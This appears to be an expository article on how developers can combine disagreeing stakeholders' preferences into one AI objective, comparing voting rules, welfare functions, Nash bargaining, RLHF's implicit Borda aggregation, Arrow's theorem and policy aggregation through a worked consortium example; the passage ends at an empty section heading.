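# Bargaining Solutions and Voting Rules for Combining Stakeholders' Preferences into an AI's Objective

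## The problem of giving one AI an objective when its stakeholders disagree

Preference aggregation is the task of combining several people's preferences into a single decision. Electorates, juries and company boards have always faced it, and scholars have studied it formally since the eighteenth century. AI developers now face it too, because a hospital's triage model or a chatbot with users in a hundred countries has one set of trained behaviours but serves people who want different things from it. Somebody has to pick a rule for combining those preferences into one objective. The main candidates are voting rules, welfare functions and bargaining solutions, which require different information about the parties and often favour different objectives. Unlike ballots, bargaining solutions also account for how well each party would do without an agreement. The most disputed question is whether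 a party that would do well without an agreement should have more influence over the AI.

A stakeholder, or party, is a person, group, firm or state whose preferences are to count. Conflicts between stakeholders can be ordinary. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, mention that when users ask a language model a controversial social question, some want a direct answer, while others care more that it avoids harm and stereotypes. A developer can remove some of the conflict by letting each user adjust the tone, but this does little about choices that affect other people, such as which requests the model refuses.

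Developers usually incorporate people's preferences into a language model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developer fits a reward model to these choices so that it can score any response, then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. If the people comparing responses disagree, a single reward model still gives each response one score, so fitting it combines their preferences whether or not anyone chose a rule for doing so.

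An invented example illustrates the choice of rule. Three organisations form a consortium to train an AI and have narrowed its objective to four candidates, W, X, Y and Z. The table gives the value each organisation puts on each objective.

| Objective | Stakeholder 1 | Stakeholder 2 | Stakeholder 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| W | 20 | 70 | 65 |
| X | 100 | 45 | 40 |
| Y | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Z | 15 | 58 | 95 |

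Each stakeholder gets 0 without an agreement, unless stated otherwise. Throughout the example, the numbers are comparable, so 60 means the same for all three stakeholders. Only these four objectives are available, so the consortium cannot toss a coin between two of them.

Stakeholder 1 strongly prefers X and places little value on W or Z. Stakeholder 2 would accept any option, and Stakeholder 3 strongly prefers Z. None of them ranks Y first.

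### What the numbers mean

The numbers are utilities, and lotteries are what give them their meaning. The mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, explained the idea with a Mr. Smith who might be sure of getting a Buick tomorrow, or sure of a Cadillac, or facing a coin toss between the two. Suppose Smith can rank all such prospects, and that his rankings meet a few conditions of consistency (if he prefers A to B and B to C, for instance, he prefers A to C). Then there is a way to assign numbers to the prospects so that the number for a lottery equals the average of the numbers for its prizes, weighted by their probabilities:

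u(A with probability p, otherwise B) = p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(B)

In the table, stakeholder 1 has 20 for W, 60 for Y and 100 for X. Since 60 is halfway between 20 and 100, this stakeholder would be indifferent between getting Y for certain and a fair coin toss between W and X. For stakeholder 2, Y at 60 is three fifths of the way from X at 45 to W at 70, so this stakeholder would be indifferent between Y and a lottery that gives W with probability 0.6 and X with probability 0.4. The consortium can use questions about lotteries to measure preferences even though it cannot adopt a lottery as its objective.

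A plain ranking contains much less information. Stakeholder 1 ranks the objectives X, Y, W, Z. A stakeholder with utilities of 100, 99, 2 and 1 for those objectives would submit the same ranking, even though it would hardly mind getting Y instead of X. Economists call information about order alone ordinal, and information that also covers strength of preference cardinal. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist John Harsanyi (2008) explains how choices between lotteries reveal strength of preference. Stakeholder 3, for example, gains 25 in moving from X to W and 30 in moving from W to Z. Because the second gain is bigger, stakeholder 3 would choose an even chance of X or Z over W for certain.

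According to Harsanyi, Kenneth Arrow and John Rawls objected to this method because choices between lotteries reflect a person's attitude to gambling, which has no obvious moral weight. Two people could care equally about every outcome and still get different utilities because one is more cautious. Harsanyi rejected the objection, but anyone who uses these utilities to decide what an AI should do for people has to decide whether he was right.

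Comparing utilities between stakeholders is harder still. Choices between lotteries determine a stakeholder's utility function except for its zero and unit, which are arbitrary. Doubling stakeholder 1's column to 40, 200, 120 and 30 would therefore describe the same preferences, so stakeholder 1's choices can't establish that its 100 for X is worth more than stakeholder 3's 95 for Z. Somebody has to make that judgement separately, and different rules require different kinds of comparison. As Harsanyi points out, adding up utilities requires gains and losses to be comparable across people, while a rule that protects the worst-off person requires comparable levels, since otherwise nobody could identify that person.

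List's *Social Choice Theory* quotes Arrow's view that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". Harsanyi answered that people make such comparisons all the time, for example when they decide which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket, and that a judgement can be mistaken without being meaningless. But he admitted that an outsider may be unable to tell whether admirers of very esoteric abstract art deeply enjoy it or are deceiving themselves. This limit matters more for a widely used AI than for someone giving away a concert ticket, because the AI's stakeholders may be about as far apart in culture as people get. The consortium example avoids this difficulty by assuming that utilities are comparable.

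### What is on offer, and what happens without a deal

The feasible set contains every combination of utilities that the parties could bring about. For the consortium, it has four points. Nash worked with a much larger set because he let the parties agree on lotteries. Any mixture of two available outcomes was then also available, which makes the set convex (a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it). His proof that the best agreement is unique relies on convexity. With four separate options, there can be ties, and a compromise halfway between two objectives may not exist.

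An outcome is Pareto efficient if no feasible change would improve it for one party without harming another. This criterion sometimes narrows the options, but here it rules out none of the four objectives, since switching from any one to any other hurts at least one stakeholder. Arrow raised the same problem about economic policy in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*. Abolishing an excise tax, with suitable redistribution, can leave everyone better off, but many redistributions would do that, and a government still needs a further principle to choose one.

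The disagreement point is the list of utilities that the parties are assumed to get if they reach no agreement, which is (0, 0, 0) in the example. An outside option is what one party could obtain on its own by leaving. With two parties these often coincide, because there is no deal if one leaves, but with three they can differ. Stakeholder 3 might be able to train a smaller model by itself, worth 50 to it, while the other two continue without it. Its outside option is then 50, so X, which gives it 40, is worse for it than leaving. A participation constraint requires that each party receive at least its outside option, so it would rule out X. Whether the consortium should also use 50 as stakeholder 3's utility in the disagreement point, and so measure its gains from there, is a separate decision.

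Some parties can also make a failure to agree worse for everybody else. For example, a firm that holds a licence the others depend on could cancel it if talks collapse. Nash's first paper excluded this threat power by assuming that no action by one person could affect the other without the other's consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to situations involving threats.

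The practical argument for considering each party's fallback is that parties who can do better elsewhere will leave, and an AI objective that drives away half its sponsors may never get built. Arrow gave the reply in a remark about welfare economics, where he saw no reason to consider only changes that injure nobody compared with the present, "unless the status quo is to be sanctified on ethical grounds". A strong fallback enters the disagreement point as the same number whether the party got it through hard work, through luck, or by seizing something.

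### Three families of rules

Voting rules are the oldest family. Ramon Llull proposed majority voting between pairs of options in the Middle Ages, and Condorcet and Borda argued over methods in eighteenth-century France. The modern theory dates from Arrow's *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), which studied all possible ways of turning individual rankings into a collective one and found that none meets a short list of plausible conditions once there are three or more options. A voting rule takes in ballots, usually rankings or approvals. It needs no utilities, no comparisons between people and no disagreement point. As stakeholder 1's ranking showed, this means that someone with a great deal at stake can cast the same ballot as someone who barely cares. Arrow accepted this because he thought nothing beyond rankings could be measured in a way that mattered for welfare. According to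 List, the economist Amartya Sen argued that a planner judging people's welfare may be justified in using more than rankings, even if rankings are enough for a vote.

Welfare functions combine everyone's utilities into a score for each outcome and rank the outcomes by score, with the highest being best. The score may be the sum of the utilities, the minimum or some other formula. Abram Bergson introduced the general notion in 1938 and left the formula to each person's ethical judgement. Most economists asked only that the score rise whenever an outcome becomes better for someone and worse for nobody. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved that the score must be a weighted sum of utilities under certain assumptions about choice between lotteries, but the theorem does not supply the weights. Welfare functions take cardinal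 utilities as input, and most formulas also require a judgement about how those utilities compare across people. They have no built-in place for a disagreement point, so the outcome with the largest sum can leave a party worse off than it would have been with no agreement, as Baumann (2022) notes in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*.

Bargaining solutions start from the disagreement point and divide up what the parties gain by cooperating. The Nash bargaining solution, from Nash's 1950 paper, is the feasible outcome with the largest product of gains. His own illustration has Bill and Jack, who own nine small goods between them and no money. In the solution Bill hands over a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. On the utilities Nash assigned, Bill comes out 12 ahead and Jack 5, for a product of 60. The odd item is the ball, which is worth 2 to Bill and only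 1 to Jack. If Bill kept it, the gains would be 14 and 4. Their total would rise from 17 to 18, but their product would fall to 56, so the ball goes to Jack. (The total has a meaning only if the two men's utilities are comparable, and Nash's rule does not need them to be.)

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced part of Nash's set of conditions and derived a different unique solution. It is the efficient outcome that gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could get. Both papers dealt with two bargainers, so applying them to a consortium of three goes beyond the case they covered.

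Nash presented his result partly as a prediction of what two highly rational people with equal bargaining skill should expect from a deal, and partly as an account of a fair bargain. A developer who builds the formula into an AI's objective is using it as an account of fairness, because the parties don't have to negotiate. A party with a good alternative may well get more in real negotiations, but it doesn't follow that the developer ought to give it more.

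### Three things named after Nash

The Nash bargaining solution is easily confused with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. The Prisoner's Dilemma shows the difference. In Baumann's version, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is mutual defection, which gives them 1 each. If that outcome is the disagreement point and the players can make a binding agreement, the Nash bargaining solution is mutual cooperation, which gives them 3 each.

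Nash learning from human feedback is a training method based on the Nash equilibrium. Two versions of a language model answer the same prompt, and a learned preference model estimates how likely people are to prefer one answer to the other. In the simplest form of the method, training aims for a version that no rival beats more than half the time. The players in this game are language models rather than stakeholders, and there is no disagreement point. Cai and colleagues accordingly list the method separately from those that combine the utilities of conflicting groups through welfare or bargaining objectives.

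### Four objectives, four winners

Each of the consortium's four objectives wins under some reasonable rule. A majority prefers W to each of the others. X has the largest sum of utilities. Y has the highest utility for its worst-off stakeholder, and it is also the Nash bargaining solution when everyone's fallback is 0. The Nash solution changes from Y to Z, with the same twelve utilities in the table, if stakeholder 3 has a good enough alternative of its own and the consortium counts it in the disagreement point.

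## Choosing the parties, their weights and what they report

The consortium started with three organisations, equal weights and a full table of utilities. A real developer must first decide who counts as a party, how much weight each party gets and what to ask them, and any of these decisions can change which objective wins.

### Who counts as a party

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) treat consulting everyone the AI will affect as the ideal, then ask what a developer should do when it can't question them all. It could draw a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let stakeholders elect representatives. Before the paper appeared, developers had been recruiting evaluators through platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork, whose workers are not a cross-section of the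 people a chatbot affects.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which benefits most users slightly but greatly harms the students who need the money. If 80 of every 100 customers are well off, a vote among individuals goes 80 to 20 against mentioning the grant, but a vote with one ballot for each of the two income groups is a tie.

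Firms and states are convenient parties because there are few of them and they can say what they would do without a deal. But a government may report preferences that many of its citizens reject, and equal weights for states would give Tuvalu as much influence as India.

Some stakeholders can't report anything. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that dedicated representatives could speak for small children and animals. Future people need representatives too, at least for decisions about human survival, which Critch and Krueger (2020) describe in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* as involving many present and future stakeholders. A representative has to guess what the children, animals or future people want, and they can't correct a wrong guess.

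Choosing a weight for future people is also hard. The Nash product is zero whenever any party gains nothing. So if a trustee for future people reports no gain from Y, and some other objective benefits everyone, Y is ruled out however small the trustee's weight. If the weight instead matched the number of people who might ever live, those alive today would have almost no influence.

### Joining forces can cost a group half its influence

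Suppose three people can divide one unit of money. Each values money in proportion to the amount, and nobody gets any unless all three agree. The Nash solution maximises the product of their shares, which gives them 1/3 each. If two of them instead bargain as a single party and split their joint share s equally, the solution maximises s(1 − s), so the pair gets 1/2 and each member gets 1/4. Economists call this Harsanyi's joint-bargaining paradox.

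The cause is a condition called symmetry. *How Good is Bargained Routing?* (2016) states it for any number of players: an agreement should not discriminate between indistinguishable players. The pair and the third person have the same fallback and the same attitude to money, so the formula treats them alike. Doubling the pair's utility function to reflect its two members doesn't change the result, because it doubles the product for every possible split, and the same split still has the highest product.

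Voting has the opposite effect. With one vote per person, the two keep two votes whether or not they organise. If they vote together, they have a majority and could award themselves the whole unit under majority rule.

One repair is to raise each group's gain to the power of its size. If group g has n_g members, utility u_g and disagreement utility d_g, the rule picks the outcome that maximises

∏ (u_g − d_g)^(n_g)

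where the product runs over all groups. The pair and the third person now maximise s²(1 − s). The pair gets 2/3, and each person is back to 1/3.

The same change also changes the winner in the consortium. With equal weights, the Nash product is 216,000 for Y and 180,000 for X, so Y wins. But suppose stakeholder 1 is an alliance of two laboratories with identical preferences, and the consortium gives it a weight of two. X then scores 100² × 45 × 40, or 18 million, and Y scores just under 13 million, so X wins.

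Group weights reproduce a bargain among individuals only if the group's utility represents its members properly. Suppose two members would gain 90 and 10. Their gains multiply to 900, but a group that reports the average gain of 50 contributes 50², or 2,500, which hides how little one member gains. Reporting the geometric mean, 30, gives the correct product of 900.

Giving each organisation equal weight also rewards splitting up. If one of the three people dividing the money could register as two parties, that person would get 1/2. Weighting by size removes this advantage, but only if somebody can check the membership figures.

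Economists have not settled on one treatment of groups. Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox*, find that forming a coalition doesn't benefit its members in pure bargaining, where there is nothing to share unless everybody agrees, but can benefit them in other situations. Vidal-Puga (2012), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the “right to talk” in bargaining among coalitions*, lets members keep their individual chances to make proposals after they join. This leads to a version of the Shapley value, which divides the gains according to what parties add to coalitions, with weights equal to coalition size. The paradox disappears for games in which a party adds more to larger coalitions. This supports weighting groups by size, but in the Shapley value rather than the Nash product.

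Ray and Vohra (2025) note that Nash's solution extends easily from two parties to any number. They add that economists still lack a widely applicable account of how to divide a surplus when smaller coalitions have outside options, for example when two consortium members could leave and build an AI together.

### What the parties can report

Conitzer and colleagues want feedback that is natural to give, informative about people's values and usable in training. Few formats meet all three criteria. Written comments are natural and informative but hard to train on directly. Asking people to sort responses alphabetically would be easy and produce usable data, but it would reveal nothing about their values. The format also limits which rules a developer can apply.

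| Report | What it contains | Rules it can feed |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Order of the options | Voting rules that use rankings |
| Pairwise comparisons | Which of two options a person prefers | Majority contests and the Borda count; welfare and bargaining rules only with further assumptions |
| Scores | Strength of preference, if the scores behave like utilities | Voting rules; sums and minimums if scores are comparable; bargaining rules if parties also score disagreement |
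| Learned reward function for each party | A predicted score for any option, including new ones | The same rules as scores, with added prediction error |

A developer can turn scores into rankings, but can't recover the scores from the rankings without new information. One person's ranking contains the same information as a complete, consistent set of that person's pairwise comparisons, but some of it is lost if pairs are missing or if the developer pools comparisons from different people. A score from 1 to 10 isn't necessarily a utility, since it may not predict the person's choices between lotteries. Bargaining rules also require each party's utility for what would happen without an agreement, but people who rate chatbot responses rarely rate that outcome.

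Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited pooled comparisons can't always show which option has the higher average utility. In their example, half the population values option B at 3 more than option A, and the other half values it at 1 less, so B is better by 1 on average. In a second population, half value B at 1 more and half at 3 less, so B is worse by 1 on average. Both populations split evenly between A and B, so any method that uses only the pooled choices must give the same result for both.

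Slightly richer questions can help. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reviews results showing that one comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from one with strong, evenly divided preferences. Under certain assumptions about the structure of preferences, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the mix of preferences in the population, and a developer could then optimise any welfare function it chose. How long people take to answer may also indicate how much they care.

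### Comparing one party's utility with another's

Each party's unit of utility is arbitrary, so the consortium could halve every number in stakeholder 1's column without changing the preferences they describe. The objective with the largest sum would then change from X to Z, and the one with the highest minimum from Y to X. The Nash product would halve for all four objectives, so the Nash solution would still be Y.

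This property is scale invariance, which *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) lists among the Nash solution's axioms as "Invariance to affine transformations". It also covers adding a constant to a party's utilities, provided the same constant is added to its disagreement utility. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has this property too. Scale invariance is useful when nobody can defend a common unit, and especially with learned rewards. In the standard model of comparisons, a party that answers consistently gets larger gaps between rewards than one that answers erratically, so summing the rewards would treat that consistency as stronger preference.

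A developer who wants to add utilities anyway could rescale each stakeholder's utilities so that their worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1. In the consortium, this moves X from the largest sum to the smallest. The new totals are 1.52 for Z, 1.51 for W, 1.49 for Y and 1.00 for X. Stakeholder 2 now counts as much as stakeholder 1, although its original utilities span only 25 points and stakeholder 1's span 85. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) uses a looser version, in which all users' utilities lie between 0 and 1, and looks for the highest average. Averaging them still assumes that one user's 0.8 means the same as another's.

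Scale invariance also has a drawback. If stakeholder 1 barely cared, so that its utilities were a hundred times smaller, the Nash solution would still be Y, even though Z would be worth 33 more to the other two combined. When utilities are comparable, as the example assumes, the Nash rule does not use information that many people would consider relevant.

### What happens when nobody chooses a rule

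A reward model fitted to comparisons pooled from different people combines their preferences by default. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, it ranks responses by a voting score called the Borda count. Here, that score is equivalent to the share of people who prefer a response to an alternative, averaged over the alternatives.

The proof concerns the Bradley–Terry model, which RLHF commonly uses to learn rewards. If options a and c have rewards r(a) and r(c), the model predicts that a person will prefer a with probability

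σ(r(a) − r(c)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Three conditions are needed: unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the options, and a reward model free to give each option any score. Training adjusts the rewards until the prediction error is as small as possible. At that point, leaving aside an optional penalty on large rewards, each option a satisfies

Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ P(a beats c)

where both sums run over the other options c. The predicted average win rate therefore equals the observed one. Since a higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, the options with higher observed win rates must get higher rewards.

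In the consortium, if each stakeholder compares every pair equally often, W wins six of its nine contests, Y five, Z four and X three. The fitted rewards are about 0.53, 0.17, −0.17 and −0.53. The model gets individual contests wrong, predicting that W will beat X 74% of the time and Y 59% of the time when the true figure is 67% for both, but it gets W's average win rate right. X comes last despite having the largest sum, because the comparisons don't record how strongly stakeholder 1 prefers it. The number of comparisons each stakeholder supplies also acts as a weight. If stakeholder 1 supplied four times as many as each of the others, X would come first.

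The Borda count can go wrong even when no majority outvotes a minority with more at stake, as another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues shows. Option A gives 60% of people a utility of 10 and the rest 0, option B gives 90% a utility of 3 and the rest 1, and option C gives everyone 2. A has the highest average utility, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. Yet B wins 65% of its contests on average and A wins 60%, so the reward model ranks B first. Ranking by Borda count and ranking by average utility agree in some cases, for instance when people's utilities vary randomly around each option's average in the same pattern for every option.

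The same paper tested the theorem on synthetic data, and the learned rewards closely followed the Borda count rather than average utility. A second experiment used real comparisons, half made for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. A reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful response higher for 25.1% of prompts designed to elicit one, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness half. This shows that pooling different standards can have serious effects, though it doesn't test the Borda formula directly.

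Later work has mostly clarified the theorem's limits. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity to Ernst Zermelo's work on tournament rankings and state the result for any distribution of candidate responses. An option's score then depends on which other options it is compared with. If someone added two slightly worse copies of Y to the consortium's list, Y would win 11 of its 15 contests and overtake W, which would win 10.

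Real reward models also have to score responses they have never seen, so they can't score every response independently. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a model with this restriction can rank one response below another even when every annotator prefers the first. This can't happen under the Borda result for unrestricted models.

The ranking also depends on how developers prepare the labels. If they replace split opinions with the majority's choice before training, the reward model ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. This helps explain two findings that seem to conflict. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that RLHF can reject a response that a majority prefers to every other. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Xiao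 and colleagues that RLHF does respect majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. With one label per pair, the data contain no split opinions, so counting votes and counting contests won give the same ranking.

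## Choosing by a vote

If the consortium fitted a reward model to pooled comparisons, W would come first even though no one had chosen a voting rule. The three organisations could instead choose a rule openly and apply it to their rankings.

| Rank | Stakeholder 1 | Stakeholder 2 | Stakeholder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | X | W | Z |
| Second | Y | Y | W |
| Third | W | Z | Y |
| Fourth | Z | X | X |

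### Four ways to count the ballots

Majority comparison takes the options two at a time. Stakeholders 2 and 3 prefer W to both X and Y, and stakeholders 1 and 2 prefer W to Z. W therefore beats every other option by two votes to one, which makes it the Condorcet winner.

The Borda count awards points by rank, here 3 for first place, then 2, 1 and 0. W gets 6 points, Y 5, Z 4 and X 3.

In approval voting, each voter marks every option it finds acceptable, and the option with the most marks wins. The result depends on how highly voters must value an option before they approve it. If each stakeholder approved only its favourite, W, X and Z would get one vote each and Y none. If each approved everything it valued at 60 or more, Y would win with three votes to W's two.

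W leaves stakeholder 1 with a utility of only 20. Switching to Y would raise that to 60 and lower the other two stakeholders' utilities by just 10 and 5, but nobody could work this out from the rankings.

Some sets of ballots have no Condorcet winner. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
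| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Majorities prefer A to B (12 to 11), B to C (13 to 10) and C to A (15 to 8), so the group's preferences form a cycle. The Borda count picks C, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first-place votes, and A then beats B. Ranked pairs discards the narrowest majority, A's over B, and picks B. Someone who knew the ballots in advance could make any of the three options win by choosing the rule.

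A maximal lottery, an idea that Peter Fishburn developed in 1984, settles such circles by chance. Let m(a, b) be the number of voters who prefer a to b, minus the number who prefer b to a. A lottery that picks each option a with probability p(a) is maximal if, for every option b,

Σ p(a)·m(a, b) ≥ 0

where the sum runs over all options a. No option then has a positive average margin over the lottery. For the 23 voters, the probabilities are 3/11 for A, 7/11 for B and 1/11 for C. A Condorcet winner gets the whole probability, so the consortium would still end up with W.

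Lotteries suit a chatbot better than they suit the consortium, because a language model already varies its answers at random. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes using maximal lotteries for alignment, and the simplest form of Nash learning from human feedback is also designed to produce one.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. He set these conditions:

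- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The collective ranking covers all the options and contains no cycles.
- If everybody prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- The collective order of A and B depends only on how individuals order those two. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Arrow proved that only a dictatorship meets all four conditions. Under a dictatorship, whenever one particular person prefers A to B, the group does too, whatever anyone else thinks.

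Every other rule therefore breaks at least one condition. Majority comparison can produce a cycle, as it did with the 23 voters. The Borda count always produces a ranking, but it breaks independence. If stakeholder 1 moved W from third place to last, W would lose its one-point lead over Y, even though nobody had changed their mind about W and Y.

A reward model gives every response a number, so its ranking can't contain a cycle. A developer who wants one reward model and doesn't want a dictator will usually have to give up independence. Conitzer and colleagues note that a similar theorem applies when the vote only has to pick a winner, not a full ranking.

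A group may still have a sensible objective despite the theorem, which covers only rules that must work for every possible set of rankings. Real preferences may be less varied. If everyone ranks options by their distance from a favourite point on a single scale, such as how cautious a chatbot should be, majority preferences can't form a cycle.

The theorem also covers only rules that use rankings. Rules that use utilities can avoid the impossibility if the utilities can be compared between people, but Sen proved in 1970 that it otherwise remains. The Nash bargaining solution doesn't need such comparisons, but it violates the equivalent of the independence condition. If one party's disagreement utility changes, the order of two objectives can reverse even though everybody values both as before.

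### The case for social choice

Conitzer and colleagues argue that training on conflicting feedback already combines people's preferences, so developers should openly choose the rule for doing so, with the help of social choice theory, which studies how such rules fail. They don't recommend a particular voting rule. They expect wider input to produce fairer systems and broader acceptance. They also point to research on voting over questions of fact, where a diverse group is less likely to miss something important.

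One proposal is to have a jury rank the responses to each prompt. The developer then combines the rankings by a stated rule and trains the reward model on the result. Ordinary RLHF has no stated rule. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and Si (2026) judge ordinary RLHF's guarantees poor by the standards of social choice theory.

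Halpern and colleagues work within this approach but identify two things that classical voting theory leaves out. First, a language model must extend what it learns to responses, prompts and people absent from the data, whereas an election covers only the candidates on the ballot. Second, the trained model's behaviour matters most in the end, and even if a reward model combines preferences well, training against it can magnify a small error into a large change in that behaviour.

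A deeper objection is that some disagreements shouldn't have a winner. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) considers how a country such as Denmark might write a constitution for a national AI model (a document of principles that developers use in training). It argues that a text which resolves every dispute represents only part of the public but presents that part's views as a consensus. It proposes marking some provisions as contested and printing the minority's wording beside the majority's, with equal standing. To qualify, a disagreement must persist after informed discussion, belong to an identifiable group and concern values, not facts that evidence could settle.

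The model still has to act when a contested provision comes up. Beltoft and colleagues suggest it could present several views, use the majority's wording by default or defer to a human. Presenting several views may work well for a chatbot discussing politics, but a triage model has to give each patient a single place in the queue, so somebody would still have to pick a rule.

Conitzer and colleagues themselves question whether every democratic norm carries over from elections to AI, but they leave the matter open. Elections treat voters alike, whereas a developer might give more weight to experienced evaluators, or less to people who copy one another.

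### Voting over everything an agent could do

The consortium is voting on only four options, but an AI agent that acts over many steps has vastly more possible policies (rules for acting in every situation). In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) worked out how to hold a vote over all of them.

Alamdari and colleagues model the agent's world as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action, which together determine the probability of each possible next state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The states and actions are the same for everyone, but each person i has a separate reward function, R_i. In principle each person could rank every policy that involves no randomness, but the environment in their experiments has 243 states and 6 actions, so there are 6^243 such policies, a number with 190 digits.

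Their solution is to describe a policy by how often it leads to each combination of state and action. Let d(s, a) be the long-run share of steps on which the agent is in state s and takes action a. The average reward, or return, for person i is then

J_i = Σ d(s, a)·R_i(s, a)

The shares can't be negative, they must add up to 1, and the agent must enter each state as often as it leaves it. These conditions are linear, so the possible lists of shares form a polytope, a solid with flat faces in many dimensions. Each point in this state-action occupancy polytope represents a policy, whose probability of taking action a in state s is d(s, a) divided by the total share for s.

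A policy's rank for person i can now be defined as the fraction of the polytope's volume made up of policies that are no better for i than this one. This is the probability that i likes the policy at least as much as one drawn uniformly at random from the polytope. Suppose an agent has one state and two actions, a and b. Person 1 wants as much a as possible, and person 2 wants as much b as possible. A policy that takes a 70% of the time then has a rank of 0.7 for person 1 and 0.3 for person 2. Multiplying either person's rewards by ten would not change these ranks.

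The volumetric Borda count adds up everyone's ranks and picks the policy with the highest total. An approval version picks the policy that the most people rank above some threshold, such as 0.9. Both can be hard to compute, although Alamdari and colleagues found workable methods for problems of moderate size.

A policy is q-quantile fair if its rank is at least q for everybody, so the criterion depends on whoever ranks the policy lowest. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a (1/e)-quantile fair policy always exists, where 1/e is about 37%, however many people there are and however sharply they disagree. The polytope's centre of mass is one such policy, because any flat cut through it leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side.

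The centre of mass does not depend on anyone's preferences, so a much better policy may exist. Their algorithm therefore searches for the highest possible q. For each value it tries, it calculates the return each person would need, checks whether any policy provides all those returns, and raises or lowers q accordingly.

### A veto in proportion to numbers

Alamdari and colleagues also adapted the proportional veto core, which Hervé Moulin proposed for ordinary elections in 1981. Its principle is that x% of the people should be able to veto x% of the options. In their version, a coalition S of the n people blocks a policy if its members all prefer to it some set of other policies that fills more than 1 − |S|/n of the volume. The core consists of the policies that no coalition can block.

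It is never empty, and a simple procedure finds a policy in it. Each person in turn deletes slightly less than 1/n of the original volume, starting with the policies that are worst for them. Some policies always remain after the last turn, and the procedure picks one of them.

Moulin's original version applies directly to the consortium. With three stakeholders and four objectives, each stakeholder can veto one objective. Stakeholder 1 vetoes Z, and stakeholders 2 and 3 both veto X. Two stakeholders together can veto two objectives, but no pair both prefer the same two objectives to W, or to Y. The core therefore contains W and Y.

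This protects minorities according to their size, regardless of their outside options. If stakeholder 1 could get 30 by leaving, W would stay in the core even though it gives stakeholder 1 only 20, because one stakeholder in three has the same veto power whatever it could get elsewhere. Similarly, stakeholder 3 would not gain a larger veto by building a good model of its own. A group with no outside option therefore keeps its full share of influence, which is the rule's main attraction for anyone who thinks bargaining rewards the strong.

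### How the rules performed in a simulation

Alamdari and colleagues tested several rules, though not the veto core, on a simulated inspection problem. An agent can monitor at most one of five warehouses at each step. An unmonitored warehouse may go from normal to risky, and then have an incident. Each simulated person cares about particular warehouses, and the researchers multiplied each person's penalties for incidents by a random factor. In one scenario, five people each care about a different warehouse. In the other, ten people care about random subsets of the warehouses.

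The results are averages over ten simulated cases, with each person's return rescaled so that 0 is the worst possible and 1 the best. The Gini index measures inequality, with 0 meaning complete equality. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the rescaled returns, so higher is better.

| Rule | Gini, 5 people | Nash welfare, 5 people | Gini, 10 people | Nash welfare, 10 people |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
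| Largest sum | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Highest minimum | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Approval, threshold 0.8 | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| Approval, threshold 0.9 | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Highest quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

The rule with the largest sum nearly ignored one person. The highest-quantile rule gave the most equal results in both scenarios, although the Borda count had slightly higher Nash welfare with ten people.

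The set-up favours the voting rules, because the random factors meant nothing. If they had measured how much each person cared about incidents, it would have been reasonable for the sum to favour some people over others. The test therefore supports volumetric voting where nobody can compare utilities, but provides little evidence about cases like the consortium, where people can. The method also needs better algorithms to handle more than thousands of people, states or actions, and a language model far exceeds that scale.

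### Votes that developers have held

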